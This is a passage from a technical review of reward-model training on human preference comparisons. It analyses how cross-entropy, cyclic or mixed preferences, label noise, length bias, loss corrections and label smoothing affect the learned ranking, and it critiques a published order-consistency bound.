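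Different instructions can have the same effect as different tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set, HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7%, and the model trained on both halves for 25.1%. This fits the theory, in which the reward model averages the two criteria regardless of which matters more for a given prompt. It doesn't test the win-total theorem, though, because annotators did not compare all the answers to each prompt equally often.

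Their remedy is to have the reward model learn a spread of values for each answer, which should be wide where the criteria conflict. In one version, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of this spread instead of its average cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

### When majorities and win totals disagree

The example with three answers worth 6, 2.8 and 2 on average also shows that cross-entropy training can depart from majority opinion even when a model could reproduce it. The majorities in that example form a consistent ranking, with A over B over C.

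Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) proved in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* that some ranking methods converge to an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition, which is strictly more general than the Bradley-Terry model. For cross-entropy training with equal comparisons, the win-total theorem implies that the learned ranking agrees with every majority if and only if $i$ has a larger win total than $j$ whenever a majority prefers $i$ to $j$. Annotators who share true scores and a symmetric link always meet this requirement. The mixed annotators above don't, since a majority prefers A to B but B has the larger win total. Rajkumar and Agarwal also proposed an algorithm based on support vector machines, a method for separating classes of data, and proved that it converges under a still weaker condition.

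A more pessimistic result came earlier, from research on search engines. In 2010, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, proved that many common ranking losses are inconsistent, meaning that minimising them with unlimited data can still give a ranking that is not the best one. To their surprise, this happened even with little noise. Their conference slides, *Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), identify two families of convex losses for which consistency fails:

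$$\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\phi(s_i - s_j) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i,j} \phi(s_i - s_j - a_{ij})$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight of the evidence that $i$ should rank above $j$. Cross-entropy belongs to the first family, where $\phi(x) = \log(1 + e^{-x})$ and $a_{ij}$ is the share of all labels in which $i$ is preferred to $j$.

This doesn't contradict the win-total proof, because the proof requires $a_{ij} + a_{ji}$ to be the same for every pair, and the weights in these formulas can vary. Inconsistency also means only that some data lead to a wrong ranking, and such data could be rare or common. Duchi and colleagues found that a linear loss with a penalty on the scores is consistent under what they call reasonable assumptions. In a later paper, *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013), they observed that existing procedures with consistency guarantees needed each person to rank all the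 items, which is rarely feasible.

### Cyclic preferences

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No order agrees with all three majorities, so there is no true order for a reward model to recover. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether comparisons define any numerical true reward beyond the ordering they imply, but in a cycle the majority preferences don't imply an ordering either.

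The win-total theorem still applies because its first half doesn't require consistent preferences. Every answer in this cycle has a win total of 1, so all three get the same score if every pair is compared equally often. The model then predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair, and its scores don't distinguish answers that divide opinion in a cycle from answers that everyone finds equally good.

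Small changes in the preference rates break the tie. If 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, then A's win rates add up to 1.1, B's to 1.0 and C's to 0.9. The model then ranks A first and C last, although a majority prefers C to A.

When some pairs are compared more often than others, whoever selects the pairs can determine which item ranks first. In the earlier cycle, where every majority is two thirds, if annotators never compare C with A, the model ranks A first, then B, then C, with gaps of 0.69 between adjacent scores. If they never compare A with B instead, B comes first and A last, and if they never compare B with C, C comes first and B last. The annotators' opinions are the same in all three cases, and the model exactly fits the label proportions for the pairs that were compared, so the training loss would not reveal the problem.

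Some methods do not need a single order. Hollender and Kraiczy describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the choice of answer as a game between two players and matches an old voting rule called maximal lotteries. Its solution is a mixture of answers that no single answer beats more than half the time. For the 70%, 70%, 60% cycle, the mixture is A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.4. A policy that maximised the reward model's score would always give A, although 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

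### Scorers that can express the order but not the gaps

The word-count scorer in the previous section failed because no weight could put the three answers in the right order. A scorer can also fail when some weights would give the right order. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this for linear scorers, which compute a weighted sum of an answer's features. They use two standards from voting theory. The first, Pareto optimality, requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the scorer gives the preferred answer a higher score. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires that if the scorer can express a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it produces that ranking. Training a linear scorer with cross-entropy can violate both, even when annotators compare all pairs equally often.

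Their construction starts with three answers and adds a near-copy of each. A version with numbers uses two features:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| A′ | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| B′ | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Two thirds of the annotators value both features equally, so they rank the answers, from best to worst, A, A′, B, B′, C′, C. The other third care only about feature 1 and want as little of it as possible, so they rank them C′, C, B′, B, A′, A. The two groups disagree about every pair except C′ and C, where both prefer C′.

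Training on these preferences gives feature 1 a weight of about 0.46 and feature 2 a weight of about 0.02. C scores 0 and C′ scores about −0.004, so the model reverses the only pair on which all annotators agree. Weights of 1 and 1 would meet both standards because they reproduce the majority's ranking exactly.

The case of A, B and C alone helps explain why training doesn't choose those weights. Annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C with the same probability, two thirds. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly, 0.47 apart, and the only linear scorer that does this gives feature 2 zero weight. Adding the copies barely changes this solution. The trained scorer reverses C′ and C, but their scores are so close that the loss on that pair is 0.695, compared with 0.693 for a tie. Ranking them correctly by any margin would require changing the weights and fitting the other pairs worse.

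The problem would disappear if every answer had its own free score. C′ and C do equally well against the other four answers, and C′ always wins their direct comparison, so its win total is higher by 1. By the same argument, free scores respect unanimity whenever all pairs are equally frequent and each annotator has a consistent ranking. They can still violate majority consistency, as in the example with mixed annotators.

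Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large learned gap between the two scores increases the loss whichever answer it favors, so disputed pairs impose this limit. Frequent comparisons and comparisons between very different answers then determine the weights within it. An explicit limit on the weights can cause the same failure even with a single annotator who never errs. In their example, the weights must have a fixed total length, and the scorer uses nearly all of it to fit one large difference and reverses a small one.

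A more flexible scorer doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomials of any fixed degree, training reverses a unanimous preference on some sets of answers. Their proof merges two of the answers into one and finds the best scores for the smaller set, without requiring that a polynomial produce them. It then places the answers so that only one polynomial of the allowed degree gives those scores, and that polynomial slopes the wrong way at the merged answer. When the two answers move slightly apart, the best polynomial changes only slightly, so it still slopes the wrong way and gives the preferred answer the lower score. The construction needs $d(d+1) + 2$ answers for degree $d$, which is 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10. A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters.

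The number of answers therefore matters as much as the type of scorer. A linear scorer with two features can give any scores to three answers whose feature vectors don't lie on a line, so in that case it respects unanimity. These theorems show that a reversal can happen but not how often it does. In each construction, the reversed answers have nearly identical features. Reversing such a pair may do little harm when a reward model picks the best of several samples. It matters more if a small difference in features reflects an important difference in quality, such as one wrong digit in a calculation.

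Ge and colleagues show that changing the loss to count only the majority's choice on each pair satisfies majority consistency but not unanimity. They offer a rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, considering at each place only the answers that a linear scorer can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and choosing the one with the most majority wins. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm for linear scorers. It produced fewer violations than Bradley-Terry training and can handle incomplete and cyclic preferences.

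Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual cross-entropy loss and change the data. They prove that a linear scorer respects unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. This condition is idealised, and majority consistency can fail even when it holds. Still, the result suggests that developers could reduce such reversals by choosing or reweighting the pairs that annotators compare.

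## How label noise changes the ranking with unlimited data

A label is wrong if it favours the answer with the lower true score. Wrong labels can reverse a ranking even if annotators share the same true scores and their careful judgements follow the logistic link exactly. Whether wrong labels change the order depends more on which pairs are mislabelled than on how many.

### Fading errors, uniform flips and errors tied to a feature

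The logistic link already implies some errors. If the better answer leads by a gap $d > 0$ and annotators have sharpness $\beta$, the chance of a correct label is

$$\sigma(\beta d)$$

These errors fade as the gap grows, because a large gap outweighs almost any difference between the personal biases that Sun and colleagues describe.

Uniform flips are label errors that swap the preferred answer with the same probability $\varepsilon$ for every pair, as a wrong click might. A label is then correct if the annotator judged correctly and no flip occurred, or judged wrongly and a flip undid the mistake:

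$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta d) + \varepsilon\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta d)\bigr) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\beta d)$$

Errors can also follow a feature of the answers. Suppose annotators reward length, so that each extra hundred words is worth $b$ in true score to them. If the worse answer is longer by $\Delta$ hundred words and $\beta = 1$, the chance of a correct label is

$$\sigma(d - b\Delta)$$

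The difference between the biases is then centred on $b\Delta$ instead of zero. This violates Sun and colleagues' assumption that the difference has the same distribution for every pair.

The table gives the chance that a single label is wrong, with $\beta = 1$. In the last column, the worse answer is 300 words longer and $b = 0.5$, so its extra length is worth 1.5.

| Gap | Logistic link alone | With 20% uniform flips | With a length bias of 1.5 |
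|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 47% | 79% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% | 62% |
| 3 | 5% | 23% | 18% |

Uniform flips barely change the error rate on close pairs, where the label is already nearly a coin toss. On distant pairs, they keep the error rate from falling below a minimum, here 20%, however obvious the better answer is. The length bias sets no such minimum, but when the better answer is shorter, as it is here, the bias pushes the error rate above 50% for any gap smaller than 1.5. If the better answer were longer, the same bias would make annotators more accurate. So when errors depend on a feature such as length, no single annotator accuracy curve (the probability of a correct label as a function of the gap) applies to all pairs.

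### Equal comparisons protect the order from uniform flips

Let $\tilde p_{ij}$ be the probability that a label favours answer $i$ over answer $j$ after flips. Subtracting one half from the flip formula gives

$$\tilde p_{ij} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\bigl(p_{ij} - \tfrac12\bigr)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, label noise shrinks the majority's margin on every pair but doesn't change which option the majority prefers. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classification in general in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). When both labels flip at the same rate, below one half, the best possible classifier for the noisy labels makes the same decisions as the best one for the clean labels.

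Intact majorities do not guarantee an intact ranking, because cross-entropy training ranks by win totals when annotators compare all pairs equally often. In a group of $n$ answers, flips change the win total $W_i$ to

$$\tilde W_i = (1-2\varepsilon)\,W_i + (n-1)\,\varepsilon$$

This is the same increasing function for every answer, so neither the order of the win totals nor the learned order changes. The result holds without a logistic link. It also holds when annotators have mixed tastes, in which case flips neither cause a reversal nor correct an existing one.

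Label noise shrinks the gaps between the learned scores. For three answers with true scores of 2, 1 and 0, flipping 20% of the labels reduces the learned scores to 1.04, 0.52 and 0. If 50% are flipped, every label is a coin toss and all the learned scores are equal. Above 50%, the learned order is exactly reversed.

### Uneven comparisons let uniform flips reverse the order

When annotators compare some pairs more often than others, flipping even 10% of the labels can reverse the order of two answers. In one example with sharpness $\beta = 5$, annotators compare answer A directly with answer C. They compare answer B only with a middling answer M, which they also compare with C.

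| Answer | True score | Learned, clean labels | Learned, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2.14 |
| B | 0.90 | 4.50 | 3.08 |
| M | 0.45 | 2.25 | 1.54 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clean labels favour A over C with probability $\sigma(5) = 0.993$. Flips reduce this to 0.895, which gives a learned gap of $\log(0.895/0.105) = 2.14$. B is two steps of 0.45 above C. At each step, clean labels favour the better answer with probability 0.905, and flips reduce this to 0.824, which gives a learned gap of 1.54. The two steps together put B 3.08 above C, and therefore above A. The model predicts that a label would favour A over B only 28% of the time, although the true figure is 60% even with the flips.

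Flips make this possible because they cap the learned gap between any two answers that annotators compare directly. No answer can win more than 90% of the labels against another, so the gap cannot exceed $\log 9 = 2.20$. A has nearly reached this cap, but B is two comparisons from C and could score up to 4.39. With M still at 0.45, B overtakes A once B's true score exceeds about 0.60. If annotators compared an answer with a true score of 0.60 directly with A, they would favour A about 80% of the time, flips included.

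Direct comparisons of A and B would correct the order, but only if they were at least about 38% as common as comparisons of each of the other pairs.

The reversal also depends on the annotators' sharpness, $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and the same true scores, A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.72, which is the right order. At that sharpness, most errors come from the annotators' own uncertainty, so the flips shrink all three gaps by nearly the same proportion.

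### Errors tied to a feature reverse pairs that annotators compare directly

Under the length bias, annotators behave as if each answer's true score were $r + bx$, where $x$ is its length. With unlimited labels and a scorer that can fit them, training recovers exactly this sum. If A's true score is 1 above B's but B is 300 words longer, annotators choose A only 38% of the time and the model scores B higher by 0.5. Collecting more labels on A and B, or comparing them through other answers, gives the same wrong order. The error does not raise the training loss, because the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels perfectly. Annotators who think longer answers really are better would produce the same labels, so we cannot tell from the labels alone that the preference for length is a mistake.

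A feature can also affect only some of the labels. Suppose annotators skip the reading a fraction $\lambda$ of the time and pick the longer answer. When the better answer is the shorter one, it wins with probability $(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(d)$, which is below one half if

$$d < -\log(1 - 2\lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ is 20%, most labels are wrong in every such pair with a gap below 0.51. If the same annotators picked at random when they skipped the reading, the effect would be the same as flipping 10% of all labels at random, and no majority would change.

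Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that asymmetric label errors are equivalent to uniform flips in reward modelling. In their noise model, labels that favour the first answer flip at one rate and labels that favour the second flip at another. Swapping the two answers also swaps the label, so randomising their order averages the two rates. This averaging works for annotators who tend to favour whichever answer they see first.

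Nishimori and colleagues' formula for an equivalent uniform noise rate fails for the example that motivates their model, an annotator who prefers answers from the language model GPT-4 to those from its predecessor GPT-3.5 regardless of quality. This annotator favours GPT-4's answer whichever side of the screen it appears on. Suppose careful annotators would choose a particular GPT-3.5 answer 60% of the time, and 40% of the labels in its favour flip. It then wins only 36% of the labels. With GPT-4's answer listed first, the formula gives a uniform rate of 24%, but uniform flips at that rate would leave the GPT-3.5 answer winning 55%.

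### A loss that corrects for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, a modified loss can undo uniform flips. Let $m$ be the learned score difference between answers $a$ and $b$, and let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ be the ordinary losses for a label favouring $a$ and a label favouring $b$. The aim is to find new losses $\hat\ell_1$ and $\hat\ell_0$ whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on the clean label:

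$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_1 + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_0 = \ell_1 \qquad\qquad \varepsilon\,\hat\ell_1 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell_0 = \ell_0$$

Multiply the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtract. The terms in $\hat\ell_0$ cancel, which leaves

$$\hat\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_1 - \varepsilon\,\ell_0}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and $\hat\ell_0$ is the same with the labels exchanged. Natarajan and colleagues derived this for classification, in a more general form that allows different flip rates for the two labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They note that it extends directly to reward models.

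For cross-entropy the formula simplifies, because $\ell_0 - \ell_1 = m$:

$$\hat\ell_1 = \ell_1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The correction adds a constant pull toward the label, equal to 0.125 when 10% of labels are flipped. If the model scores $a$ above $b$ by 2, the correction raises the pull of a label favouring $a$ from 0.119 to 0.244, and the pull of a label favouring $b$ from 0.881 to 1.006. Mistaken labels also pull harder, but correct labels outnumber them. If the gap of 2 is right, 80.5% of the pair's labels should favour $a$, and the corrected pulls then cancel exactly. The extra term is linear in $m$, so the loss remains convex in the scores.

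The minimum on a single pair is now at

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{\tilde p - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = p$$

which is the clean probability. In the example with A and B, the correction turns 0.895 back into 0.993 and 0.824 back into 0.905. A scores 5.0 again and B scores 4.5. The errors that the logistic link implies remain in the labels, as they should, because they carry the information about the size of the gaps.

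The expected corrected loss equals the expected clean loss for every set of scores, not only at the minimum. Training on the corrected loss therefore gives the same scores as training on clean labels, even if the scorer can't fit all the probabilities. The resulting ranking also has every reversal that clean labels would have caused.

Another approach leaves the loss alone and applies the flips to the model's prediction, so that training fits $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)$ to the labels. Christiano and colleagues did this, assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to 5% flips. If the scorer can match every probability, the minimum of this loss is in the right place, so it also repairs the order of A and B. Chowdhury and colleagues still object that the loss is biased, because its average differs from the clean loss. *Making Deep Neural Networks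 Robust to Label Noise* (2016) compared the two approaches on image and text classification and found that correcting the predictions worked better than correcting the loss.

### Losses that do not need the flip rate

Nishimori and colleagues propose replacing cross-entropy with a symmetric loss, for which the losses of the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. One example charges $\sigma(-m)$ for a label favouring $a$ and $\sigma(m)$ for a label favouring $b$, which sum to 1. If the clean label favours $a$, the average loss over uniform flips is

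$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon$$

Flips rescale the loss and add a constant, neither of which moves the minimum, so nobody has to know $\varepsilon$.

However, this loss ignores the size of each majority. On a single pair, the best score difference is infinite whether 51% or 99% of the labels favour $a$. In the example above, we can then learn only that A beats C, M beats C and B beats M, so the order of A and B is undetermined. If annotators also compare A and B directly, this loss ranks A first however rare those comparisons are, whereas uncorrected cross-entropy needs them to reach the 38% share.

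Nishimori and colleagues also argue that a loss preserves the order if minimizing it on any single pair gives the majority's choice the higher score. They assume that annotators may compare any pair and that majorities agree with the true scores. Cross-entropy is such a loss, but the guarantee also requires that one set of scores can fit every pair at once. If annotators only rarely compare A with B, A with M and B with C, the example meets both assumptions, but cross-entropy still ranks B first.

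### Label smoothing shrinks the gaps further

Label smoothing is a common technique that replaces a label of 1 with a slightly smaller number, such as 0.9, and a label of 0 with 0.1. With smoothing of size $\alpha$, the loss for a label favouring $a$ is

$$\bar\ell_1 = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_1 + \alpha\,\ell_0 = \ell_1 + \alpha m$$

The extra term has the opposite sign to the one in the corrected loss. Smoothing weakens the pull of every label by $\alpha$, and once the model's confidence in the label passes $1-\alpha$, even an agreeing label pulls the scores back together. The minimum on a pair is at

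$$\sigma(m) = \alpha + (1-2\alpha)\,\tilde p$$

Label smoothing applies the flip formula a second time. *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2020) describes smoothing as equivalent to injecting symmetric noise into the labels. Smoothing by 10% on top of 10% flips has the same effect as 18% flips. In the example, it lowers A to 1.49 and B to 2.29, so B still comes first. With clean labels, smoothing by 10% would itself reverse the ranking, giving A 2.14 and B 3.08, the same scores as with 10% flips.

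*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts smoothing and correction on one scale by allowing negative smoothing. If clean labels would do best without smoothing, the best setting under 10% flips turns a label of 1 into 1.125 and a label of 0 into −0.125. These are exactly the weights that the corrected loss gives to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$. Clean labels may do better with some smoothing, for instance because it reduces overconfidence on limited data. Flips then provide part of that smoothing. If the best targets for clean labels are 0.85 and 0.15, ordinary smoothing still helps below 15% flips, and negative smoothing is better above that.

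The main argument for smoothing is that it helps when data are limited. Lukasik and colleagues found it competitive with loss correction under label noise. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that, for models that memorise their training labels, smoothing has a substantial chance of generalising better than correction when each example has few labels. If an example's only label is wrong, a corrected model fully memorises the error, while smoothing reduces its effect.

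Some developers smooth labels by different amounts depending on how strongly annotators say they prefer an answer. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, cite targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels of preference and object that these numbers are arbitrary. With unlimited labels, the targets determine the gaps between learned scores. If annotators always call one answer "significantly better" than C, it scores 2.94 above C. If a chain of five answers starts from C and annotators always call each one "negligibly better" than the one before, the last scores 3.10 above C. It therefore ranks above the "significantly better" answer, whatever the true scores are.

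### A wrong estimate of the flip rate

If the true flip rate is $\varepsilon$ and the corrected loss assumes $\hat\varepsilon$, the minimum on a pair is at

$$\sigma(m) = \tfrac12 + \frac{1-2\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}\,\bigl(p - \tfrac12\bigr)$$

If the estimated flip rate is too low, some of the label noise remains after correction. Assuming 5% when the true rate is 10% leaves noise equivalent to a 5.6% flip rate, and B still ranks above A, 3.63 to 2.73. The assumed rate has to reach about 9.6% before A comes first.

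Overestimating the flip rate makes the model overconfident, most of all on pairs with wide gaps. At an assumed rate of 10.5%, A's score rises from 5.0 to 7.7. Suppose B's true score were 1.1 instead of 0.9, with M halfway between B and C. B would be the better answer but would score only 5.7, so overcorrection would reverse the order in the other direction. Just above 10.5%, the labels favour A over C more often than the assumed flips allow. The corrected loss then has no minimum and falls without limit as A's score rises. The same thing happens at any assumed rate when a pair has only one label, so training needs some limit on the scores.

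When annotators compare all pairs equally often and finite scores minimise the loss, a wrong estimate of the noise rate that is below 50% changes the gaps between scores but not their order. This is because each answer's score is still the same increasing function of its win total.

In practice, developers choose the rate by trial. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% on the HH-RLHF data and got the best accuracy on held-out labels with 10%. Held-out labels contain flips too, but if the flips are uniform, a model with accuracy $q$ on clean labels has an average accuracy of $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$ on noisy ones, so the more accurate model still scores higher on average.

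This reasoning fails when labeling errors depend on a feature of the responses, such as length, because a model that has learned the annotators' length bias also agrees better with held-out labels that share it. Correcting for uniform flips makes the mistake worse. In the pair where B is 300 words longer, assuming 10% flips increases B's undeserved lead from 0.50 to 0.63. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a similar failure for Dr. DPO, another method designed for noisy labels, which performed worse than plain DPO when 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to length.

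Natarajan and colleagues' general formula can remove one-sided flips if the feature and both flip rates are known. Let $\rho_s$ be the chance that a label favouring the shorter answer flips, and $\rho_l$ the chance that a label favouring the longer one does. If the shorter answer wins a share $\tilde p$ of the noisy labels, its clean share is

$$p = \frac{\tilde p - \rho_l}{1 - \rho_s - \rho_l}$$

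Suppose that 20% of the time, annotators pick the longer answer without reading. Then $\rho_s$ is 0.2 and $\rho_l$ is 0. A shorter answer that is better by 0.2 wins only 44% of the noisy labels, and the formula recovers the 55% it would win without noise.

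## Two published bounds on order reversal

The calculations so far start from the annotators' behaviour and find the scores that cross-entropy training would reach with unlimited labels. Two papers instead start from a trained model and use the rate at which it errs or disagrees with labels to bound how often it reverses a pair.

### Sun, Shen and Ton's order-consistency bound

Developers can check whether a reward model agrees with annotators, but not whether it agrees with the true scores. Sun and colleagues wanted to show that high enough agreement with annotators guarantees agreement with the true scores.

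They assume that annotators judge wider gaps more accurately. Annotator accuracy, $\xi(d)$, can be any increasing function of the gap $d$ with values between 0.5 and 1. The logistic and normal links both qualify, with or without uniform flips.

The premise of their proposition is that the model's ordering matches a label with probability at least $1 - \delta\epsilon$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon$ is below 0.15. In this section $\epsilon$ is a limit on error or disagreement, not a flip rate. The proposition has two conclusions. Except at gaps that together account for at most a share $\delta$ of the pairs, the model orders a pair with gap $d$ correctly with probability at least

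$$(1-\epsilon)\,\xi(d)^2 + \epsilon\,\bigl(1-\xi(d)\bigr)^2$$

The other conclusion covers all pairs together. Let $\kappa$ be the share of pairs for which $\xi(d)$ is below $\sqrt{1 - 3\epsilon + \epsilon^2} + \epsilon$. Then the model orders at least this share of pairs correctly:

$$1 - 4\epsilon - \kappa - \delta$$

If $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1, for example, the model has to match 99% of labels. At a gap where annotators are right 95% of the time, the model is then right at least 81% of the time. Over all pairs, the bound is 50% minus $\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the share of pairs on which annotators are right less than 94.3% of the time.

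Sun and colleagues renumbered Proposition 9 as Proposition 3.3 in the conference version but left its statement, constants and proof unchanged.

### A shorter argument gives a stronger bound

The proof begins with Markov's inequality. If a model disagrees with 1% of labels on average, at most 10% of pairs have gaps at which it disagrees with 10% of labels or more. The disagreement is below $\epsilon$ at all other gaps.

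The next step of the proof adds the probability that the model agrees with a correct annotator to the probability that it agrees with a mistaken one, and wrongly treats the sum as the probability that the model is right, even though a model that agrees with a mistaken annotator is wrong. The proof also mistakenly multiplies by $\xi(d)$ twice instead of once, which produces the squares in the formula.

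The bound is still true, because a simpler argument proves something stronger. The model is right whenever the annotator is right and the model agrees. The annotator is right with probability $\xi(d)$, and disagreement can remove at most $\epsilon$ of that, so the model's accuracy at gap $d$ is at least

$$\xi(d) - \epsilon$$

The bound from the simpler argument exceeds the published bound by $(1-\xi)(\xi - 2\epsilon)$, which cannot be negative when $\xi$ is at least 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is below 0.15. If annotators are right 90% of the time and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the simpler argument gives a lower bound of 85% on accuracy, and the published formula gives 77%.

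The difference is much larger for all pairs together. Without dividing pairs by gap, the same reasoning shows that the model's accuracy is at least the annotators' average accuracy minus $\delta\epsilon$. If annotators are right 99% of the time and the model matches 99% of their labels, it orders at least 98% of pairs correctly. When $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1, the accuracy guaranteed by the published bound is at most 50%, no better than chance. The condition that defines $\kappa$ already guarantees an accuracy of $1 - 2\epsilon$ at a given gap, so replacing $4\epsilon$ with $2\epsilon$ would raise the overall figure from 50% to 70%.

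### The premise requires very accurate annotators

Suppose annotators are right with probability $\xi(d)$ on every pair with gap $d$. The best prediction for a fresh label, one not used in training, is that it favours the better answer. This prediction is right only as often as the annotators are, so no model can be expected to match fresh labels more often than that. If a model meets the premise, the annotators' average error is at most $\delta\epsilon$, which is always below 15%. With $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.1, it is at most 1%.

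The overall guarantee is weak even for annotators that good. At 1% annotation error, the most favourable choice is $\delta = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, which guarantees at most 60% accuracy. In general, if the average annotation error is $e$, the guarantee is at most $1 - 4\sqrt{e}$. It can exceed 50% only if the error is below about 1.6%, and it is zero or less once the error reaches 6.25%.

The annotators in Sun and colleagues' worked example don't meet the premise. The example draws the true scores of two answers to a prompt from the same normal distribution and uses a logistic accuracy curve with sharpness $\beta$. If the standard deviation of the scores is 1, annotators with $\beta = 1$ mislabel 32.5% of pairs, and those with $\beta^2 = 10$ mislabel 15.7%. In their experiments, the default simulated annotators mislabel 28 to 30% of pairs.

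The premise also limits how many close pairs there can be. A model can keep its disagreement with fresh labels below 10% only at gaps where annotators are right more than 90% of the time, which under the logistic link with $\beta = 1$ means gaps above 2.2. If $\delta$ is 0.1, at most a tenth of the pairs can have smaller gaps, so the proposition hardly applies to the pairs that annotators find difficult.

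Annotators make fewer errors when they compare answers whose scores are further apart. Sun and colleagues prove that comparing answers to different prompts raises average annotation accuracy, provided that the accuracy curve is concave and the score distributions for all prompts share one symmetric, single-peaked shape. In the worked example with $\beta = 1$, if the prompts' average scores also follow a normal distribution, with nine times the variance of the scores within a prompt, comparisons across prompts would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 84.3%, just short of what the premise requires. Even if accuracy were high enough to meet the premise, the guarantee would cover a mixture made up mostly of pairs with wide score gaps. Answers to the same prompt would be as close together as before, and a model could reverse many of those pairs with little effect on its average accuracy.

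A model can match its own training labels much more closely by memorising them. If every answer appears in only one pair and has its own free score, the model can reproduce every label, including the mistakes. Its accuracy on those pairs then equals the annotators' accuracy. Memorisation can produce the example with 90% accuracy and 5% disagreement, but the example can't arise with fresh labels if annotators are equally accurate on all pairs with the same gap. It can also arise if the annotators' mistakes follow a feature such as length and the model learns to predict them.

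### Models that are more accurate than their annotators

Neither the published bound nor the simpler one, $\xi(d) - \epsilon$, can exceed the annotators' accuracy. But a reward model can order pairs better than any single annotator, because training averages over many labels. Afsharrad and colleagues cite Im and Li (2025), who show theoretically that learning can still be effective under moderate noise if the data are well structured.

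Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on every pair. A model that orders all pairs correctly will disagree with 30% of fresh labels. The proposition's premise allows at most half that much disagreement, so the proposition doesn't apply to a perfect model. The simpler argument does apply, but it guarantees only 40% accuracy because it allows for the possibility that every disagreement is the model's mistake.

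With fresh labels we can do better, since the annotator's mistakes are then independent of the model's. Let $q$ be the model's accuracy at a gap where annotators are right with probability $\xi$, and let agreement be the share of fresh labels that the model matches there. Solving the previous section's formula for held-out labels, with $1-\xi$ as the flip rate, gives

$$q = \frac{\text{agreement} - (1-\xi)}{2\xi - 1}$$

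If annotators are right 70% of the time and the model matches 68% of their fresh labels, the model orders 95% of pairs correctly.

The table shows the three calculations for a model that disagrees with 10% of fresh labels at each gap. The annotators follow the logistic link with $\beta = 1$.

| Gap | Annotators' accuracy | Published bound | Simpler bound | Model's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
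| 2.5 | 92.4% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 86.8% | 88.2% | 91.5% |

When the model agrees with annotators 90% of the time, both bounds rise with the gap, while the model's actual accuracy falls. Annotators' mistakes cause most of the 10% disagreement at a gap of 2.5, but they are rare at a gap of 4, where most of the disagreement comes from the model's mistakes.

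The exact calculation, like evaluation on held-out labels in general, overstates the model's accuracy if the model has learned a bias the annotators share, such as a preference for longer responses. The simpler bound still holds.

### Agreement and cross-entropy can favour different orders

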